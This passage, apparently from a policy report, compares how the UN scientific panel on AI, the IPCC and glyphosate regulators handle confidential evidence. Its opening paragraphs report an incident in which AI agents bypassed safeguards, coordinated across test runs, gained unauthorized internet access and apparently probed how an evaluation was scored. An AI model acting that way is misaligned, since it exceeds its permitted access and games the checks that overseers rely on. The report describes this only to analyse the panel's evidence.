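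The panel is less careful when it moves from describing events to explaining them. According to dpa-AFX's summary, agents bypassed safeguards, coordinated across separate test runs through an internal software tool, and gained unauthorized internet access. Logs can establish all of this. The summary also says that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group's benefit, which is an interpretation of what the agents did and wrote. METR was more tentative about motives, saying that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an effort to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

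The panel's most serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. To check whether this explains the incident, an assessor would need to know how OpenAI trained the models involved, and perhaps to repeat the test with models trained differently. Laboratory studies make the explanation plausible, and Bengio notes that misaligned goals have been observed elsewhere. But according to the press release, basic cybersecurity practices also "were overlooked", and better containment might have stopped the breach whatever goals the agents had. The breach alone is therefore weak evidence of how often training produces such goals.

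The press release's tone is also bolder than its caveats justify. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and dpa-AFX used the word "unravelling" in its opening sentence. At the event on the same day, two panel members, Joëlle Barral and co-chair Maria Ressa, asked for calmer and more nuanced language about AI risk.

Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. This invitation may bring in useful evidence, but companies can decline it without giving a reason. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres noted a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The panel cannot demand records, but such an institution might one day be able to obtain them.

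### Donors, employers and conflicts of interest

The resolution told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources". At the February press conference, a journalist pointed out that the UN was running out of money, and Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

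Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions for this support, does not separate money from in-kind help, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They say none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that the panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists without giving people the means to check.

Some members work for AI companies. Barral leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory, according to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page includes the private sector among members' backgrounds and lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. The preliminary report gives only the members' names and countries.

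Members from industry know how developers test their models, which is valuable on a panel that cannot see the tests. But having them on the panel would complicate any request for confidential data. OpenAI could reasonably object to giving raw test records to a body that includes a rival company's executive. The panel could let a smaller working group read the files, which the resolution permits, but the other members would then have to accept its findings on trust.

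The dispute sharpened four days after the September brief, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a serious admission for a body that presents itself as independent, but it does not establish that a donor influenced a finding. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts, so its drafters evidently expected some to have them. It is also unclear which way such ties would bias the panel. An investor in OpenAI might want a mild verdict on the Hugging Face incident, while a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous might welcome an alarming one.

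The panel does have safeguards. Its members are formally UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. No more than two may share an affiliation. The panel had full discretion over the July report, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the September press release. This partly answers a question Tucker and colleagues raised in July about whether governments would filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's main summaries.

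These safeguards mainly protect against people who might give members orders. They work less well against less direct influences, such as a member's shareholdings or hope of another grant. The panel could address much of the criticism by publishing the declarations members already have to make and listing how much each donor gave.

### Are the panel's questions political?

The panel calls its mandate "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's questions are "fundamentally political" because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk requires a view of what AI is for, however evenly the panel weighs the evidence. McNeil also sees a contradiction in the report. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries,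 and doing so would require investment and technical help from those same companies.

Parts of the report support him. The panel writes that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, and that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General may help pay for development. Both ideas may be good, but a scientific panel that the Secretary-General selected should expect some suspicion when it speaks well of his proposals.

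Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argues that policies built on this definition will overlook those people too. This criticism is too strong for the report as a whole, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, also says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. It applies better to one line of the later press release, where the panel wrote that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them.

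The definition also affects what evidence an assessor looks for. Test results may be enough if harm comes mainly from a model's behaviour, but if it comes from people's decisions, an assessor also needs to know who approved a test, what warnings they had and why they went ahead. Developers also hold the records of those decisions, and are probably even less willing to share them than test scores.

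The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. That leaves the panel time to ask developers for specific records. Even without the power to compel answers, it could publish what it requested and who refused.

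## The IPCC: open sources, recorded review and graded uncertainty

The UN panel on AI issued its first report without any rules for handling evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has detailed rules, some of which it adopted after an embarrassing mistake. Its rules cover unpublished evidence as well as journal articles, so an AI assessment could look to them for a procedure to copy.

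Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. The panel is made up of governments, 195 of them according to the IPCC, and thousands of scientists volunteer their time. The IPCC does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, scientists assess existing research for the member governments in three reports, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it.

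### From outline to author teams

Each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. The IPCC (2013) sets out these steps in Appendix A to its principles, which covers the process from the first outline to the correction of errors. Because governments settle the questions before any author starts work, they have little reason to complain later that the report is irrelevant.

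Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A small elected bureau for each of the three reports selects from the nominees and may add people whom nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, gender balance, and a mixture of new and experienced authors, and then tell the governments how far it succeeded. Guterres had no comparable duty when he chose the members of the UN panel on AI.

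Nominations for the 2021 physical-science report closed in October 2017, and the bureaus chose the teams three months later. The IPCC counts 234 authors from 64 countries, 41 per cent of them from developing countries or economies in transition. This total includes 36 review editors, who do not write. The others are 31 coordinating lead authors, who oversee the main parts of the report, and 167 lead authors.

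### Drafts, comments and replies

The lead authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. A revised draft then goes to governments as well as experts for at least eight more weeks. Each government has to combine its ministries' views into one set of comments.

Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The editors may not write or review that chapter, and they give the governments a written report at the end. The authors must record in the text any scientifically valid view that does not fit the consensus. Readers of the UN panel's July report, which refers to a "broad consensus", have no such record.

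The 2021 report cites more than 14,000 publications. According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed it. They sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in a final round. The total of 78,007 is nearly 400 comments for each of the 198 writers. About three-quarters of the IPCC's member governments did not use their right to comment.

IPCC drafts are confidential until governments accept the report, and reviewers may not quote or circulate them. The IPCC then posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so anyone can look up what an oil-producing country wanted changed and how the authors answered. Readers of the International AI Safety Report cannot look up OpenAI's comments or the replies to them.

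Under its 2013 rules, the IPCC also lists every reviewer's name and affiliation in the report, although anonymous expert review was on the agenda when it revised its procedures in Kampala (IPCC, 2011). Academics risk little by criticising a chapter under their own names, but an employee of an AI developer who knew that a published test result was misleading might stay silent under the same rule.

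### Government approval, line by line

Governments "accept" the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced, but the authors remain responsible for the content. Governments "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers, and their delegates discuss and agree every line. In 2021, approving the summary of a report of around 3,000 pages took two weeks of online meetings, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*.

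Government approval makes the IPCC's reports more influential, because a government can hardly dismiss a sentence that its own delegates accepted. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) cites approval as one reason for the reports' influence, and notes that they contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The main objection is that approval turns a scientific summary into a negotiated text. Delegates work by consensus, so one who dislikes a sentence can hold out for it to be made vaguer or removed. The rules give the scientists some protection. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and delegates should consult the coordinating lead authors to ensure this. This makes it difficult to insert a false claim but does little to prevent omissions, since a summary that leaves out an unwelcome finding is still consistent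 with the chapters. The omitted finding remains in the 3,000 pages of chapters, but few ministers will look for it there.

In principle the science determines the summary, but the summary can also affect the wording of the chapters. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list these changes for the governments.

### Evidence that is not in a journal

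The IPCC prefers peer-reviewed work but accepts that governments, companies and research institutions hold crucial information. Authors may use their reports after checking the quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. The IPCC does not accept blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications of scientific results.

Much of the developers' evidence in the International AI Safety Report would probably be admissible under these rules, because a company's published account of its tests is an industry report. The UN panel's figure for how much code AI writes would not be admissible, because it came from a blog post. IPCC authors also couldn't use a result that a developer's engineer described to them by phone, whereas the UN panel has no published rule against this.

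Authors may even cite unpublished material if they can fully justify it and if experts and reviewers can get hold of it. Annex 2 of the IPCC procedures describes what has to happen to any source that the public can neither find nor buy:

1. The author sends the full reference and a copy to the technical support unit, the staff who assist the working group.
2. During the review, the group's co-chairs give the source to any reviewer who asks for it.
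3. The source appears in the report's reference list like any other.
4. After publication, the secretariat keeps a copy in case someone reports an error.

A source can therefore support a finding without being public. This is the closest the IPCC comes to using confidential evidence, but it wouldn't satisfy a developer with a secret to protect, because too many people could request the document. 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed the 2021 report, and Annex 2 doesn't require reviewers to accept confidentiality terms before reading a source. The procedure suits material that is merely hard to find, such as a government report that never went on sale.

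### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 report falsely claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the error led critics to question the rest of the report. In March 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC worked. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) lists the glacier error as background to this review. By the time of the request, according to the InterAcademy Council, the IPCC's impartiality on climate policy was in dispute as well as its accuracy.

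The review cost $950,000 under a contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. Twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, met three times, interviewed people and posted a questionnaire for the public. They examined procedures and did not reassess the science. The main recommendations in the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) were:

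- stronger management, since Shapiro thought that the old structure had made the IPCC less agile than it needed to be
- more openness about how it selects participants and what kinds of information it assesses
- a plan for responding quickly to a crisis
- more consistent descriptions of uncertainty across the three working groups

Shapiro also reported that a Dutch government agency had examined the problems in the 2007 report and concluded that they did not affect its key findings. The evidence for human-caused warming did not depend on the glacier claim.

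Funding from a parent body is an obvious weakness in an independent review. To offset it, the InterAcademy Council had twelve outside experts read the draft and two monitors check that the committee had considered the experts' comments. But it kept the draft and the review procedure confidential to protect the deliberations. The committee urged the IPCC to be more open, but published less about the review of its own draft than the IPCC now publishes about its reviews.

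The IPCC has a protocol for correcting errors, which came out of rule changes made at several meetings from 2011 onwards. Anyone who thinks they have found a mistake can write to the secretariat, which passes the claim to the current co-chairs. If the co-chairs or the bureau consider it worth pursuing, they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs appoint a small group to look at the text. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the report. Most of these stages have a two-month limit. When the people involved agree that there is an error but cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC's chair signs a public "Contested Erratum", which describes the problem and notes that it is unresolved.

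The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. New research and differences of opinion are left for the next report. This limit is sensible because reviewers unhappy with the outcome could otherwise reopen the argument.

The IPCC seems not to have followed the review's advice that authors flag unreviewed sources. Annex 2 does not require a flag and puts every source into the same reference list. The International AI Safety Report helps readers more in this respect by marking company documents with an asterisk.

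### How the authors grade uncertainty

The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales for expressing uncertainty. The UN panel on AI lacks calibrated language of this kind.

The first scale is for **confidence**, meaning how sure the authors are that a finding is valid. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings, they judge their confidence to be very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, so two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same combination. Confidence is not a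 probability, and "high confidence" does not stand for any percentage.

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a level of confidence. When only one of the two is strong, they assign a level of confidence if they can. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they must give either a level of confidence or a quantified measure of uncertainty.

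The second scale is for **likelihood**, the probability that something has happened or will happen:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges are meant to overlap and have fuzzy edges, so an outcome with a 95 per cent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". If authors know enough to give a more exact range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, they should use the numbers instead of the words.

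Authors should normally state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. "Likely" then means that the probability is at least about two in three and that the evidence is good enough to support that number. If they know only the direction of a change, or its rough size, they state their confidence and leave likelihood out. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

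Applying this method to AI would change some prominent sentences. The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An IPCC author would have to rate the evidence and agreement behind this claim, and might well choose "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. That would sound less impressive, but a minister would learn from it that the experts disagree and have little evidence.

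Each grade also needs a **traceable account**, a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors got from the evidence to the grade. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own estimates before the group discussion starts. The UN panel on AI could adopt this practice immediately at no cost.

### How readers understand the terms

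A fixed scale works only if readers interpret its terms as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed members of the public sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50 per cent than the scale allows, with "very likely" read as less probable than intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. The same pattern appeared in many countries. Readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the sentence also gave the numerical range, which is an easy change for any assessment body to make.

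Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem larger. They warn that framing matters too, because a 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Both effects matter for an assessment of AI risk, which may have to describe an unlikely catastrophe to readers who have never experienced one.

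### Do consensus reports understate the danger?

The glacier claim exaggerated a danger, but some scholars think the IPCC more often understates dangers. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a mild one.

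The standard example is the range for future sea-level rise in the 2007 report. It left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the authors did not think they understood the process well enough to quantify it. They disclosed the omission, but people quote a range more readily than its caveat. An engineer who planned a sea wall using the upper figure would not have planned for the worst case.

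Leaving the process out was defensible, since a guess might have been badly wrong in either direction, but the published range looked complete when it was not. A chart of AI test results is misleading in the same way whenever developers withhold the alarming ones. The 2010 guidance helps a little. It encourages authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes and warns that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete understanding.

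It is also hard to show that understatement is habitual. A forecast that later proves too low may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and critics remember the cases that support their view.

### The dispute over the next reports

The IPCC is much slower than the International AI Safety Report. For the IPCC's 2021 report, more than three years passed between the nominations and the cut-off for new literature on 31 January 2021. Delay matters less in climate science, because last decade's measurements of the oceans are still useful, while a test of a three-year-old AI model mostly describes a product that few people use.

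The seventh round of reports may take even longer, because governments cannot agree when to publish it. They failed for the sixth time in a row in October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical-science group, told Reuters that such timetables usually take "a matter of minutes" to approve. Some governments want all three reports before the UN climate summit of late 2028, when countries will complete the second "global stocktake" of their progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to follow in 2029.

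European countries and small island states lead the first camp. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reported that ministers from 35 countries signed a letter warning against separating policy from the science. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are prominent in the second camp. They argue that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists from poorer countries, who have less time for unpaid work and struggle to publish their research before the deadline.

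The concern about inclusion is real, since 59 per cent of the 2021 authors came from developed countries, and Kenya, which is not a major oil producer, shares it. But large oil producers are also among those asking for more time, and Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called the debate a "stalling tactic" by some countries. Russia's economy ministry replied that tying the science to a UN negotiation would threaten the IPCC's independence. The case for delay is weaker than its supporters claim, because the poorer countries disagree about it. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the group of least developed countries has criticised the delay, and that Zambia suggested the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still protect their participation, for instance by not letting review periods overlap.

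An earlier date might also achieve less than the first camp hopes. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules under discussion. Even the two fastest would deliver the report on impacts in July 2028 and the one on limiting climate change in September or October, after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June. Ministers could still use the reports at the summit, but the experts doing the technical work beforehand would have to work without two of the three.

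The dispute soon spread to funding. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions from its members, and its biggest funder, the United States, has left. President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 tells US agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other bodies as soon as possible (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*). US officials and federal scientists had reportedly already stayed away from an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025 (Business Standard, *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*).

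In early December 2026 the remaining members approved a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said that opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the work, but gave up after China joined the majority. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments again postponed talks on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

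These governments put the reports at risk through their control of the schedule and the budget, without needing to dispute a scientific finding. Given the six failed meetings, the UN panel on AI seems better off without a government plenary, though it too needs donors.

### If reviewers cannot see the source

Several of the IPCC's safeguards would work just as well with confidential evidence. A bureau can still choose a balanced team, authors can write down their estimates before a discussion, and the likelihood terms mean the same thing whether or not a test report is public.

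Using confidential data would weaken expert review most. A reviewer who is not allowed to read a developer's test report can object to the authors' reasoning but cannot check whether they copied a number wrongly or overlooked a flaw in the test. Comments and replies on passages that rely on the report would have to be redacted before publication, making it hard for later readers to judge the exchange.

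The error protocol would also lose much of its value. The secretariat could keep the file confidential and show it to an investigating committee, but someone must first suspect a mistake, and an outsider like Graham Cogley could hardly do that without seeing the source.

The confidence scale is also hard to apply to confidential results. Authors rate agreement largely by how far the scientific literature agrees, and there is no literature on a result that only one company and a few assessors have seen. At most, those assessors could report that they agreed with one another, which is a much weaker claim. Authors could still give a partly traceable account by describing who ran a test, how many times, and whether anyone repeated it, without printing the results. Intelligence agencies also attach confidence levels to judgements from secret sources, but their readers have to take the grading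 on trust.

Government approval might break down altogether, because delegates from nearly 200 countries would have to agree on a sentence whose basis most of them had no right to examine. A government that had seen the confidential evidence could demand softer wording and claim that the evidence supported it, and delegates who had not seen it could not check this.

The review editors might solve part of this problem. There are only two to four per chapter, they do not write the text, and they already report to the governments in writing. A developer might let such a small group read a confidential file under an agreement, and the editors could then state publicly whether the authors had described it fairly. They would catch a misquoted figure or a selective summary. But they could not replace the hundreds of outsiders who read an IPCC draft, one of whom may know more about a particular glacier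 or test than any of the authors.

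## Glyphosate and Tamiflu: assessments that depend on companies' unpublished studies

The IPCC lets its authors cite an unpublished document only if reviewers can read it. Assessors of pesticides and medicines have often lacked that safeguard, because the companies selling these products pay for most of the safety tests and have traditionally kept the full reports private. In assessments of the weedkiller glyphosate, one body refused to use such reports and two others relied on them. Researchers assessing the flu drug Tamiflu first relied on a summary of the company's trials and later read the full reports, so their conclusions before and after can be compared.

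### Three assessments of one weedkiller

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, a product of the American company Monsanto, which Bayer later bought. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, convened 17 experts from 11 countries, who classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2015) bases this classification on "limited" evidence from exposed people, many of them farmers, that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, "sufficient" evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals, and "strong" evidence that it damages DNA.

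The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in the food chain, was already reviewing glyphosate because its EU approval was about to expire. Germany wrote the draft assessment, and experts from EFSA and the other member states reviewed it. In April the European Commission asked EFSA to take IARC's findings into account. In November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". According to an EFSA fact sheet (2015), all but one of the member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA later refused to release the experts' names or their declarations of interest.

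The third body was the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a group of experts that the WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In May 2016 it found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet, according to WHO (2016). Two bodies affiliated with the WHO therefore seemed to contradict each other within 14 months.

### What each body accepts as evidence

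IARC has the strictest rule. For studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms, its experts may use only reports "published or accepted for publication in the openly available scientific literature" (quoted in IARC, 2017) and government reports that are open to the public. The rule is meant to let any scientist check the evaluation.

IARC's experts left out some of the manufacturers' animal studies even though summary tables of them had been published in online supplements to journal articles, because the tables lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. Some of the test results that AI developers publish might also fail to meet that standard.

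The EU's rule is broader. Its pesticide law bases the cancer assessment on the tests it requires of the manufacturer, which do not have to be published, and on "other available data and information, including a review of the scientific literature". JMPR also accepts manufacturers' unpublished studies, and its reports carry a notice that most of the evaluations rest on "unpublished proprietary data". The notice adds that national authorities should not approve a product based on an evaluation unless the owner of the data agrees or the authorities have received the data themselves.

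A body that accepts unpublished studies usually sees more evidence. A page by Bayer, an interested party, quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as saying that it used 15 animal cancer studies of glyphosate, while IARC used only eight. But readers have to trust the officials who read the other seven.

IARC's rule can also exclude evidence that no company is withholding. The Agricultural Health Study follows more than 50,000 farmers and pesticide applicators in two American states. IARC's experts had the study's early results, which showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but judged the follow-up too short for them to outweigh other studies. By 2015 the researchers had data from a longer follow-up but had not published them. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of IARC's expert group had known about these data. IARC replied that its secretariat had not been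 informed and that the group had considered no unpublished results from any study. When the researchers published the longer follow-up, they again found no clear link with the disease.

### Why the bodies disagreed

The unpublished studies were one of at least four reasons why EFSA and IARC reached different conclusions. In a later court case, EFSA and its opponents agreed that the difference lay in those studies. But the press release that the court cites for this, EFSA's *Glyphosate*, describes the additional studies only as "one of the reasons for reaching different conclusions".

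The disagreement between EFSA and IARC comes partly from different data. EFSA apparently had three mouse studies and two rat studies that IARC could not use. Two of the mouse studies reportedly showed kidney tumours becoming significantly more common as the dose rose, so IARC might well have reached the same conclusion even with all five.

IARC and JMPR could both be right about glyphosate, because IARC assesses hazards and JMPR assessed the risk from residues in food. A hazard is something that can cause cancer under some circumstances, while the risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people receive. JMPR's statement, quoted in The Western Producer's *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert*, refers to "human-relevant doses" in rodents. Glyphosate could therefore be a hazard to a farmer who sprays it every week and a negligible risk to someone who eats bread.

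This explanation does not work for EFSA, although people often apply it to all three bodies. EFSA also judged the hazard, because EU law generally bars a pesticide classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen, almost regardless of the dose. In a reply to Christopher Portier, an American scientist who had led an open letter against its conclusion, EFSA pointed out that the EU's classification criteria use IARC's own definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence, so the two bodies disagreed despite applying similar definitions. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR (2016), announced that JMPR had confirmed BfR's and EFSA's conclusions. That overstates JMPR's finding, which was about food residues and is compatible with EFSA's view of the hazard but does not establish it.

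**Pure glyphosate and the products farmers use** may also differ in their effects, because the products contain other chemicals that could themselves be harmful. According to GreenFacts, EFSA's cancer assessment concentrated on pure glyphosate, while IARC considered both. This distinction mainly affects the human studies, since farmers are exposed only to the products. IARC based its finding of "sufficient" evidence in animals on pure glyphosate, and found "strong" evidence of DNA damage for both pure glyphosate and the products.

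The largest cause of the disagreement between IARC and EFSA was probably how they weighed the studies. Both could read the published human studies, so secrecy cannot explain why they interpreted them differently. IARC's experts pooled these studies and found a statistically significant association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, even with the Agricultural Health Study included. Most of EFSA's reviewers did not think the same studies showed that glyphosate causes the cancer. An outside expert quoted in Lincoln Daily News said that EFSA weighed all the evidence together, whereas IARC would let one positive study outweigh several negative ones. That description of IARC is too simple, because IARC pooled the human studies.

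In the animal studies, IARC's experts gave weight to rare tumours and to tumour counts that rose with dose. EFSA also compared the counts with historical controls, the tumour rates in untreated animals from earlier experiments. If untreated mice at a laboratory often develop a certain tumour, a few cases in a new study are weak evidence that glyphosate causes it. This method is reasonable, but outsiders had to ask EFSA for the historical figures. Secrecy made the disagreement over how to weigh the evidence harder to settle, though it did not cause it.

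### The court cases over access

Several people asked EFSA for the studies. In April 2014, Anthony Tweedale requested two studies of pregnant rabbits that EFSA had used to set the amount of glyphosate a person can safely consume each day. EFSA at first refused completely, arguing that disclosure would reveal the owners' know-how and commercial strategy. The General Court of the European Union recounts the dispute in the first part of *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019).

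In March 2016 four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the cancer studies. Their request eventually covered 75 unpublished studies, and EFSA gave them the raw data and findings as tables and figures. It withheld the materials and methods sections and the discussion of the results. EFSA argued that the tables were enough for scientific scrutiny and that the companies had invested heavily in the studies.

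The position was odd, because a toxicologist can make only limited use of a table of tumour counts without knowing how the laboratory kept the animals, prepared the doses or examined the tissue.

The four members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important. In March 2019 the court annulled EFSA's refusals in both cases. Its reasoning in the General Court of the European Union's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) runs as follows:

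1. EU bodies must normally refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it.
2. For information that "relates to emissions into the environment", the law presumes that this public interest exists. The body may not weigh it against commercial interests.
3. Farmers spray glyphosate onto fields, so its release is a reality and not a hypothesis.
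4. The public must be able to check whether officials assessed an emission correctly, so the rule also covers studies of its effects on health.
5. EFSA therefore could not rely on the companies' commercial interests. Whether outsiders could have checked its work from documents already published was irrelevant.

One step in the court's reasoning is a little strained. EFSA objected that the laboratory animals had received far higher doses than people do, and earlier case law excludes data from tests that used doses well above the permitted level. The court answered that the purpose of the studies was decisive.

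The judgments were a clear victory for openness, but they came late. The EU had already renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017, and Tweedale had waited almost five years. The judgments also offer little help to someone who wants an AI developer's test results. The court applied a special presumption about emissions into the environment and did not decide that the public's interest in safety data generally outweighs commercial secrecy. A language model's answers to biology questions are not such an emission in any ordinary sense.

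### What the EU now publishes, and when

The EU was already changing the rules by the time of the judgments. A citizens' campaign called StopGlyphosate had prompted the reform, according to World Law Group's *Strengthened Transparency in the EU General Food Law Regulation* (2019). The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) has applied since 27 March 2021. It covers applications on which EFSA gives a scientific opinion, and it makes publication of studies the default, so people don't have to request a study and then sue for access.

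When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must tell EFSA the title, scope, laboratory and planned dates without delay, so EFSA knows about the study before there are any results. Laboratories in the EU must report the same study separately. If the company later leaves a notified study out of its application without a valid reason, the application is inadmissible. The company can resubmit with all the studies included, but EFSA then waits six months before it begins to assess whether the application is valid.

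This addresses the problem of selective sharing, as when a developer runs ten tests and shares only seven. EFSA would know about all ten from two separate sources, and a company that left out three would face a delay.

Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it promptly publishes a version from which the company has removed the passages it considers confidential, with each deletion marked. The public can then point to other relevant studies. EFSA decides on each claim of confidentiality within ten weeks. If it rejects a claim, it can publish the passage two weeks after telling the company, unless the company asks for reconsideration. The company may also go to court.

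The permitted grounds for secrecy are narrow. A company has to show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests, and the information must normally concern one of four subjects:

- how it makes the product
- its commercial links with producers or importers
- its suppliers, market shares or business strategy
- the exact composition of the product

Details of manufacture or composition lose this protection if they are relevant to safety. EFSA must also publish any information that forms part of its conclusions on foreseeable effects on health, even if it earlier accepted that information as confidential.

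Companies fear that rivals will use published studies to get their own products approved without paying for tests. The regulation keeps the existing data exclusivity rules, so anyone may read a study but a competitor may not freely use it in an application. Similar rules could reassure AI developers about the money they spend on tests. They would not protect a developer whose test report reveals how its model works, because a rival could learn from the report without citing it.

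The regulation still has gaps. EFSA publishes its list of notified studies only after it receives the related application, so the public may never learn of a study that persuaded a company not to apply. If a company withdraws an application before a final decision on confidentiality, the disputed material stays secret. A company with worrying results can therefore avoid disclosure by not applying or by withdrawing its application, much as AI developers could withdraw from METR's later Frontier Risk Report.

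In exceptional cases of serious controversy, officials can also order new research to check the evidence. Neither of the AI assessments has this power. EFSA's strongest advantage is that a company cannot sell a new pesticide in the EU without an approval. The UN panel on AI could copy the notification rule, but a developer that ignored it would lose nothing.

Greater openness has not ended the scientific argument. EFSA reassessed glyphosate in 2023 and found no critical area of concern, and the EU renewed the approval until December 2033.

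### A published review with hidden authors

In late 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted one of the most influential papers on glyphosate, a review it had published in 2000 under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Emails released in a lawsuit in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had written much of it. One employee proposed handling a new paper the same way, saying that the company would do the writing and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak".

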